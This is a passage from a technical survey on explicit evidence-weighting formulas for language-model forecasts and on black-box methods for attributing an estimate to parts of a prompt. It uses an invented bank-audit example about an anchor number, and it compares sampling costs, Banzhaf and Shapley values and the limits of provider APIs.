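The formula did worse even though Murphy scaled its weights by whichever factor worked best on these same questions. For results rated in isolation, the best factor was 0.05, so the formula almost ignored them.

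LEAP's coarser labels, its grouping of related sources and its data-based priors may explain why it did better. It was also compared with a weaker baseline, since a single forecast from one long prompt is easier to beat than a summary the model revises throughout its search. Together, the two studies don't support the general claim that explicit formulas make forecasts more accurate.

### An audited share-price forecast

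For numerical answers, LEAP represents the prior and each piece of evidence as a bell curve. The forecast is the average of the curves' centres, each weighted by 1 divided by the square of its curve's standard deviation. Chen and colleagues publish the calculation for one case, the highest price of Apple shares on 23 January 2026.

| Source | Value | Standard deviation | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
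| Prior, from seven recent daily highs | $250.74 | $7.52 | 57.5% |
| Previous day's high | $250.74 | $12.54 | 20.7% |
| Nasdaq quote | $247.65 | $12.40 | 21.2% |
| 15 other items | – | – | under 1% |

The forecast was $250.16, with a standard deviation of $5.70. Without the Nasdaq quote, it would have been $250.83. The actual high was $249.41, so the all-at-once forecast of $249.00 was closer.

The published figures also show a probable error that a reader could not have found in a paragraph of reasons. The forecast seems to count the previous day's high twice, because the prior comes from recent daily highs and has exactly the same value as that high. Removing the duplicate lowers the forecast by only $0.15 but widens the standard deviation to $6.40, so the original forecast was too confident.

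One discarded item, an analyst's target price of $190, resembles an anchor. The model had treated it as an estimate of the next day's high. LEAP rejects values more than four standard deviations from a data-based prior, and this one was eight away. With the published weights, keeping it would have lowered the forecast by about $0.85, more than any item that LEAP kept did.

### Factors, multipliers and essay scores

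An earlier system applied the same formula to general factors instead of retrieved documents. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, have a model list the factors that matter to a type of decision, such as accessibility when choosing a site for a charging station. The model then gives verbal probabilities, such as "likely", for up to 128 combinations of factor values. BIRD converts these into numbers and fits a probability pⱼ to each factor value so that

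Odds of the outcome ≈ p₁/(1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₂) × …

This is the additive formula with a prior of 50%. Two factor values with probabilities of 75% and 60% give odds of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, or a probability of 82%. When the details of a case don't determine a factor, BIRD averages the resulting probabilities over that factor's possible values, so the final figure is not a simple sum in log-odds.

Feng and colleagues tested whether the probabilities showed which of two details supported an outcome more, or whether both supported it equally. BIRD's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.59, compared with 0.29 for GPT-4 with written reasoning and 0.33 for guessing. When the task was to choose the more likely outcome, BIRD beat written reasoning on all three datasets with Llama 3.1 but on only one with Llama 2. These comparisons left out cases that matched none of BIRD's factors.

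Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, start from a quantitative model, such as one that estimates the chance of a share price passing a threshold from its volatility. Their agent then multiplies the odds by one number for each development outside that model. On questions from two prediction markets, this improved the Brier score with GPT-5.4 from 0.134 to 0.123 (Polymarket) and from 0.103 to 0.087 (Kalshi). On 369 threshold questions, the starting probability alone scored 0.098 and the multipliers lowered this only to 0.094, so most of the accuracy came from the quantitative model. The same agent carries out every step, so it could choose multipliers that lead to an answer it already favours, which is harder in LEAP because it uses separate calls.

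Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, propose a way to split a judge's overall score into named features. The judge compares two essays, picks the stronger one and lists the qualities in which it is better. After another model has grouped these qualities into features, a statistical model gives each essay a score on every feature, so that

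Log-odds that the first essay wins = sum of the feature gaps + position effect

If the first essay leads by 0.8 on vocabulary and 0.5 on organisation but trails by 0.3 on grammar, the gaps add up to 1.0, which gives it a 73% chance of winning if there is no position effect. The position effect measures a judge's preference for either the first or the second essay, regardless of quality. It reached 2.6 in size for one judge, enough to give the essay in the preferred position a 93% chance of beating an equally good one.

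Arnaudo and colleagues tested four judges on 100 essays from each of two collections. The rank correlation between the total scores and human scores was 0.89 to 0.92 for one collection and 0.77 to 0.86 for the other. Each total is exactly the sum of its feature scores, but the judge itself makes only an overall choice each time, and the researchers fit the sum to many such choices afterwards.

The judge's choices determine only the total, so the method divides it among features using the reasons the judge cites. The judge reports these reasons itself and can omit something that influenced its choice. For example, the prompt told judges not to treat length in itself as a difference in quality. If a judge favoured longer essays anyway and cited their vocabulary, the method would credit vocabulary. Arnaudo and colleagues checked that the cited qualities follow the fitted gaps. Predicting citations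 from the gaps gave a Brier score 3% to 23% lower than assuming that a judge cites each quality at a fixed rate.

### Evidence that overlaps or interacts

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. Suppose two articles report the same poll, and each is assigned a ratio of 3. If the starting probability is 20%, multiplying both ratios gives odds of 0.25 × 3 × 3 = 2.25, or a probability of 69%. Counting the poll only once, as it should be, gives 43%.

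LEAP prompts the model to name the underlying source of each item of evidence and keeps one item per source. This reduced the average number of items from 5.1 to 4.4 on the 60-task subset. Without the grouping, the average gap between the forecasts' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.088 to 0.158. The grouping fails if the model misses a shared source, as it may when two reporters repeat the same rumour without citing it.

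Murphy's scaling factor is a cruder remedy. Raising both ratios in the poll example to the power of 0.5 gives √3 × √3 = 3, which is correct for two copies of one poll, but it would wrongly halve the log-odds weight of two independent polls.

Separate judgments can also miss evidence that matters only in combination. One document might report that a merger will go ahead if a regulator approves it by Friday, and another that the regulator approved it on Thursday. A model given only the second document may give the approval too little weight. Rating each item in light of the earlier ones would solve this, and Murphy's results improved when the ratings took earlier evidence into account. But removing an item would then take more than simple arithmetic, because the model would have to rate every later item again.

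### The judgments still need explaining

The formula shows how much weight an item had but not why the model gave it that weight. Anchoring can affect each judgment, as it can any other number from a language model. In the three-item example, an irrelevant number that raised the third ratio from 2 to 3 would raise the forecast from 43% to 53%.

Separate calls do make such an error easier to find. An investigator can change the number in one item, repeat only that judgment and calculate the effect on the forecast. An anchor in the question is more dangerous because every call includes the question. If it raised all three ratios by 20%, the odds would be multiplied by 1.2³ ≈ 1.73 and the forecast would reach 56%. LEAP repeats each judgment and reduces its weight when the answers disagree, but repetition can't remove a bias that affects every answer equally.

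The form of the question also affects the quality of the judgments. When Murphy asked directly for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the answers were inflated and often had the wrong sign. Cao and colleagues had a language model review their agent's multipliers for share prices after the outcomes were known. It rated 73% of the directions as correct and 66% of the sizes as about right, and found more overstatement than understatement. These figures are only a rough guide, because the less likely outcome can still follow a correct ratio. For example, starting from even odds, an event with a likelihood ratio of 2 in its favour fails to happen one time in three.

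An influence can also be missing from the formula. Cao and colleagues examined share-price forecasts that resolved on 22 April 2026 and found that news of a ceasefire involving Iran had been a main cause of a broad market rally. Their agent included the ceasefire as a factor in only about half of these forecasts, although the news often appeared in its search summaries.

### When the exchange is worth making

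A system like LEAP explains its own forecast, not the one the model would have given alone. For a question about the winner of a rugby championship, the all-at-once method gave Portugal 33% and LEAP gave Georgia, the eventual winner, 80%. LEAP's contributions show that the official tournament page supported Georgia most, but they don't explain why the model's own forecast favored Portugal. An investigator also can't assume that the model combines evidence by the same formula internally. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that every model it tested changed its probabilities less than Bayes' rule required, although larger models came closer.

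This limitation doesn't matter if the combined forecast is the one people will use. The approach suits an organisation that makes many similar forecasts, has a base rate from past data, and can gather evidence whose items can each be interpreted separately. The organisation can also test the table of likelihoods as outcomes arrive. If "strong support" means a ratio of 5.7, items with that label should be 5.7 times as common when the answer is yes as when it is no.

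The approach is a poor choice when the pieces of evidence make sense only together or when no reasonable prior exists. In other cases, the organisation can run both methods on past questions and compare their Brier scores. If the explicit formula does worse, the difference is how much accuracy the organisation gives up to be able to check the weight of each piece of evidence.

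## Explaining one estimate from a closed model

An organisation that uses a commercial model may have to explain a single number with only text to work from. Suppose a bank asks a closed model for the chance that a restaurant will close within two years, and the model answers 45%. Besides the question, the prompt contains four sentences, which give the restaurant's rent, its savings, the owner's experience, and the fact that a random-number generator returned 80 for this file. The bank wants to know how much the 80 contributed to the 45%.

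### What the providers return

Whether a closed model returns token probabilities depends on the provider, the model and the interface. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025; revised 2026) lists OpenAI's Chat Completions, Cohere's Chat and, for some models, Gemini's generateContent among the interfaces that return them. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini Live do not return them.

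OpenAI's place on that list doesn't cover many of its newer models. As of August 2026, OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* warned that the available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. On OpenAI's developer forum, the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, in a copy from May 2026, quotes the error to expect from the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". A user in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, says that no OpenAI reasoning model has returned logprobs since o1-preview. Forum posts are weaker evidence than documentation, but one test request will show whether a given model returns logprobs.

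Whether Google's models return log-probabilities also depends on the interface. In December 2025, a reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* confirmed that Gemini did not yet return them through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface. Closed models that do return log-probabilities can limit them to the most likely tokens, as GPT-4 and Gemini do according to the undated blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*.

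Anthropic does not return Claude's full reasoning. Its documentation page *Thinking*, in a version from late 2026, explains that the visible text is a summary written by a different model. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, hide even the summary unless the user requests it, and no setting reveals the full reasoning. Several of these models might also refuse a request to include their reasoning in the answer. In July 2026, OpenAI listed a "generate_summary" setting for its reasoning models.

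The bank should therefore plan for an audit that uses only the printed answers. Radvand and colleagues recommend repeated sampling when an interface hides the probabilities. When they tested whether a given model had written a text, 1,000 samples worked nearly as well as exact probabilities in most settings. The bank needs fewer samples because it is only estimating an average.

### Four fields and 400 calls

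Suppose the bank begins the audit by running the original prompt 25 times and gets an average of 38%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The 45% was then 7 points above average, well within the normal variation. Every run used the same prompt, so no sentence in it can explain those 7 points, and the bank can explain only the 38% average.

It treats the four sentences as features and keeps the question in every prompt. Any combination of the sentences still reads as normal English, unlike the broken prompts in the wheel study. There are 16 combinations, and the bank runs each of them n times. The Banzhaf value of the 80 is the average of eight differences, one for each combination of the other three sentences. If s is the standard deviation of single answers, each of the 16 averages has a variance of s²/n, so

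Standard error = √[16 × (1/8)² × s²/n] = s / (2√n)

With s = 10, an error of 1 point requires n = 25, or 400 calls in total. Halving the error to 0.5 points would take 1,600 calls.

Suppose the audit gives these invented results:

| Other sentences in the prompt | Pairs of prompts | Average effect of the 80 (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | +16 | 2.8 |
| one | 3 | +10 | 1.6 |
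| two | 3 | +8 | 1.6 |
| all three | 1 | +6 | 2.8 |

The Banzhaf value is 9.5 points, with a standard error of 1. The Shapley value is 10 points, with a slightly larger standard error of 1.2 because its weights are less even. But the effect of the 80 in the prompt the bank sent is 6 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 11.5. This last estimate is much less precise than the two averages because only 50 of the 400 calls used the real prompt or its counterpart without the 80.

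A plain comparison would use all 400 calls on those two prompts. With 200 runs of each, the standard error is √(100/200 + 100/200) = 1 point, the same as for the Banzhaf value, but the comparison covers only one sentence. The full set of 16 prompts gives Banzhaf values for all four sentences with the same error, because every answer comes from a prompt that either includes or omits each sentence. Testing all four by plain removal, with 200 runs of the original prompt and 200 of each shortened one, would take 1,000 calls.

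These figures assume that answers vary equally for all 16 prompts, but answers may vary more when the model has less information. If the standard deviation were 20 points for half of the prompts, the same precision would take about 1,000 calls instead of 400, so a few trial calls on the shortest prompts are worth running first.

Repeated sampling can also miss rare answers. A user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* suggests that newer OpenAI models may accept a sampling setting without applying it, and always sample only from the most likely tokens that together hold 98% of the probability. If so, some unusual estimates would never appear, however often the bank repeated the prompt.

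Anthropic charges for all the reasoning a model generates, even when the user sees none of it. If each call takes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, explaining one two-digit estimate with 400 calls uses 800,000 tokens. Users can't turn reasoning off in some models, including Claude Opus 5.5. In others they can, but doing so may change the estimate they want to explain.

### Twenty features

Most real prompts contain more than four facts. Twenty features have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, too many to call the model even once for each.

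The bank can instead draw combinations at random, including each feature with a probability of one half. To estimate a feature's Banzhaf value, it subtracts the average answer without the feature from the average answer with it. As in the four-sentence audit, every call contributes to the estimate for every feature, so the number of calls needed for a given precision doesn't necessarily rise with the number of features.

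Random selection does add a source of error. The prompts with the 80 and the prompts without it now contain different mixtures of the other 19 features, so part of the difference between the averages comes from those features. Write t for the standard deviation that they cause in the model's average answer, and N for the total number of calls. Then

Standard error ≈ 2 × √[(s² + t²) / N]

With s = 10 and t = 15, reducing the error to 1 point takes about 1,300 calls. That is far fewer than a million, but more than three times the 400 that would be enough if the other features had no effect. The permutation estimator from the loan study, which gives Shapley values, would need about 4,200 calls just to reduce the noise from repeated answers to the same level.

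Testing 20 features also creates false alarms. If none of them had any effect, one on average would still appear significant at the 5% level. Grouping related facts, such as all the figures about rent, reduces both the false alarms and the number of queries needed.

Fitting one equation to all the answers can remove much of the error that the other features introduce. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this with the sentences in a document. It deletes random sets of sentences, records the probability of the model's original response each time, and fits a linear equation with one weight per sentence. In one example, 32 altered documents were enough to score 98 sentences.

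That saving depends on the assumptions that only a few sentences matter and that their effects add up, so that deleting two sentences changes the result by the sum of their separate effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a fitting method called LASSO, which penalises large weights and sets many small ones to zero. In their summarisation and question-answering tests, few sentences usually had a substantial effect on a response. But LASSO could also give an anchor with a small effect a weight of zero, and collecting more answers to the same prompt would not show that the penalty had removed it.

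The method also relied on exact probabilities, which came from two open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 printed estimates that have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the average answers with and without a sentence would have a standard error of at least 3.5 points. An auditor who sees only the model's text would need many more than 32 calls to detect an effect of a few points.

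### Training a substitute for the model

Another way to reduce calls to a closed model is to train a separate system on the model's prompts and responses, then use that system to estimate which parts of a new prompt mattered. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents one that needs no calls to the closed model after training.

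Rezaee and colleagues first trained a network to distinguish real pairs of prompts and responses from mismatched ones. A second network then learned to select the prompt sentences that best matched a chosen sentence of the response. Training took 20,000 calls. They compared this system with LIME, an established method that alters one prompt many times and fits a simple model to the results. LIME used 1,000 calls for each prompt, so the trained system needed fewer calls in total after 20 prompts. Compared with an audit that uses 400 calls for each prompt, it would need fewer calls after 50 prompts.

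To test the explanations, they gave the model only the selected sentences and measured how far its new response still implied the original one. They then repeated the test with only the unselected sentences. The table shows the difference between the two results for biographies that the models wrote from lists of facts. Higher is better.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained system | 0.108 | 0.228 |
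| LIME, using text only | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| The model's own scores for the sentences | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

The trained system did much better than random selection. Rezaee and colleagues conclude that it also did better than the models' self-explanations, but on this measure it did so only for Llama. LIME, which queries the model about the prompt being explained, did slightly better than the trained system with both models. LIME's lead was much larger on a measure of sentence similarity, where it scored 0.30 and the trained system scored 0.02.

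GPT-4o-Mini was the only closed model whose responses Rezaee and colleagues tried to explain, and they used a different test for it. They checked whether their system's choices agreed with those of other language models. Agreement shows that the choices are plausible, but not that the selected sentences affected the response. None of their tests used numerical estimates. The system represents each sentence as a list of numbers that captures its general meaning, and the lists for "The chance is 45%" and "The chance is 35%" may be almost the same. The system could therefore identify the sentences about the restaurant but miss a ten-point effect of the 80.

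### Swapping one word at a time

In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) replace one token in a prompt with another of similar meaning, collect many of the closed model's responses to the original and altered prompts, and compare the two sets. Because responses to the same prompt also vary, they count a token as important only if changing it makes a larger difference than this normal variation.

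That comparison suits a model whose answers vary randomly, but the score only measures how different the texts are. It has no direction or natural unit, so it can't show that an estimate rose by eight points. For the restaurant, the bank could compare the numbers instead of the surrounding text.

Choosing a similar replacement is a bigger problem for anchors. The token most similar to "80" may be "81". If the model's answer moves by about a third of the change in the anchor, as in the human wheel experiment, this swap will shift it by about 0.36 points. If the answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, it would take about 12,000 calls for that shift to be twice its standard error. A strongly anchored model could therefore appear insensitive to the number. Replacing 80 with 20 would give a far clearer result.

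Rauba and colleagues demonstrated the method on advice about a legal contract and a patient. They had no known correct explanations to compare its results with and did not test numerical estimates. In the medical example, none of the five highest-ranked words had a significant effect. They take this as confirmation that the model was stable, but a test with too few responses would give the same result for an unstable model.

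### Using an open model as a stand-in

An auditor might also send the prompt to an open model and apply the gradient or circuit methods that can't be used on the closed one. For example, the method of Shilpika and colleagues needs a probability for every possible replacement of a token, which they note is easy to get when a model runs locally.

The explanation would then be about the open model. Rauba and colleagues ranked the words in a prompt by their effect on the responses of seven models. The rank correlations between GPT-4 and the five open models were between −0.07 and 0.04, which is no better than unrelated rankings. Even GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had a correlation of only 0.14.

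Some of this disagreement may be noise. If few words have a detectable effect, each model's ranking is partly random, and even two identical models could disagree. Ranking the words twice for the same model would show how much agreement to expect. But anchoring also differs widely between open models (Jhang's indices were 0.95 and 0.04), so an auditor who picked the wrong open model as a stand-in could reach the opposite conclusion about the 80.

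An open model can still help plan the audit. If it reacts strongly to two of 20 facts, the bank can test those two on the closed model first. But the bank should not rule out the other 18 based on the open model's reactions.

### What better access would fix

Token probabilities would save the bank most of its calls if the model answers directly, but not if it reasons first.

Access to the full reasoning would show whether Claude mentioned the 80. If a summary leaves it out, either Claude didn't mention it or the second model omitted it when summarizing. The bank also can't edit the hidden reasoning and have Claude continue from it, as Macar and colleagues did with open models. Claude's interface returns the reasoning encrypted, and the server ignores any text a user adds to the hidden block before sending it back.

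With a copy of the weights, the bank could also be sure that the model stayed the same. A provider can change a closed model during an audit or withdraw it afterwards. In August 2026, OpenAI listed some models under dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, and others under names ending in "latest". It had announced that it would shut down two of the "latest" models, gpt-5.2-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest, on 10 August. If it did, nobody could repeat an estimate from either model in September.

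Running the prompts in random order offers some protection against a change to the model during the audit. Suppose the bank runs every prompt with the 80 on Monday and every prompt without it on Tuesday, and an update overnight raises all estimates by 5 points. The comparison will then understate the effect of the 80 by 5 points. In random order, the update would affect both groups about equally. The bank could also run the original prompt 50 times at the start and 50 times at the end, then compare the averages. This would reveal a large change but could miss a small one, because the difference between the averages has a standard error of 2 points.

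### What full access would leave unsolved

Interactions between features cause the same difficulty in open and closed models. Suppose the prompt mentions the 80 twice. Either mention alone raises the estimate by 8 points, and both together also raise it by 8. Deleting one mention has no effect, so plain removal gives each a score of 0, while Shapley and Banzhaf values give each a score of 4. A reader could wrongly conclude from the 0 that the number is harmless, or from the 4 that deleting one mention would lower the estimate by 4 points. Treating the two mentions as one feature gives the correct total of 8, but an investigator must suspect that they overlap to think of grouping them.

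Access to the weights would also not determine which attribution method to use. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that researchers should therefore report a method's assumptions, such as its reference point, along with the scores.

A high score for an apparently irrelevant feature can also be misleading. Suppose a restaurant's monthly sales include income from a one-off festival, and festivals have no connection with closures. A good forecaster will subtract the festival income to find the normal level of sales, so it will affect the forecast. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) calls such a feature a suppressor variable and criticises Shapley values, Integrated Gradients, LIME and other methods for assigning importance to it. The score correctly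 shows that the model used the festival income, but it would be a mistake to conclude that festivals predict closures, or that the forecast is biased because it depends on them. A random number avoids this ambiguity because it has no connection with the restaurant or any other figure in the prompt.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit. Any attribution method that is complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete, since their scores add up to the total change in the payoff, and linear, since their scores for the sum of two payoffs are the sums of the scores for each. The theorem holds for moderately rich classes of models, a condition neural networks easily meet. It applies to common uses of attribution, such as predicting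 how the output responds near a given input, finding features the model should not rely on, and advising a person how to change a decision.

An invented example shows how this kind of failure can happen, though it is not the proof. The table gives two models' average estimates for the restaurant when the prompt contains different random numbers.

| Random number | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
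| 10 | 30% | 30% |
| 80 | 38% | 38% |
| 90 | 40% | 33% |

Only the random number changes between the prompts, so a complete method that compares 80 with 10 must give it a score of +8 in both models. The score doesn't show that raising the number to 90 would raise one model's estimate and lower the other's. Banzhaf values are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but with only one changed feature they also give +8 and don't show this difference either.

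Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues state a narrower result, which concerns methods with two particular properties. They also suggest defining the task first, because simply running the model repeatedly can then do better than many complex attribution methods.

This advice suits a closed model because it requires only text. The bank can put 90 in the prompt to find out what a 90 would do. It can also test whether the estimate for this restaurant depended on the 80 by deleting the sentence containing it and comparing 200 answers with 200 from the original prompt, which measures the average effect to within about 2 points.
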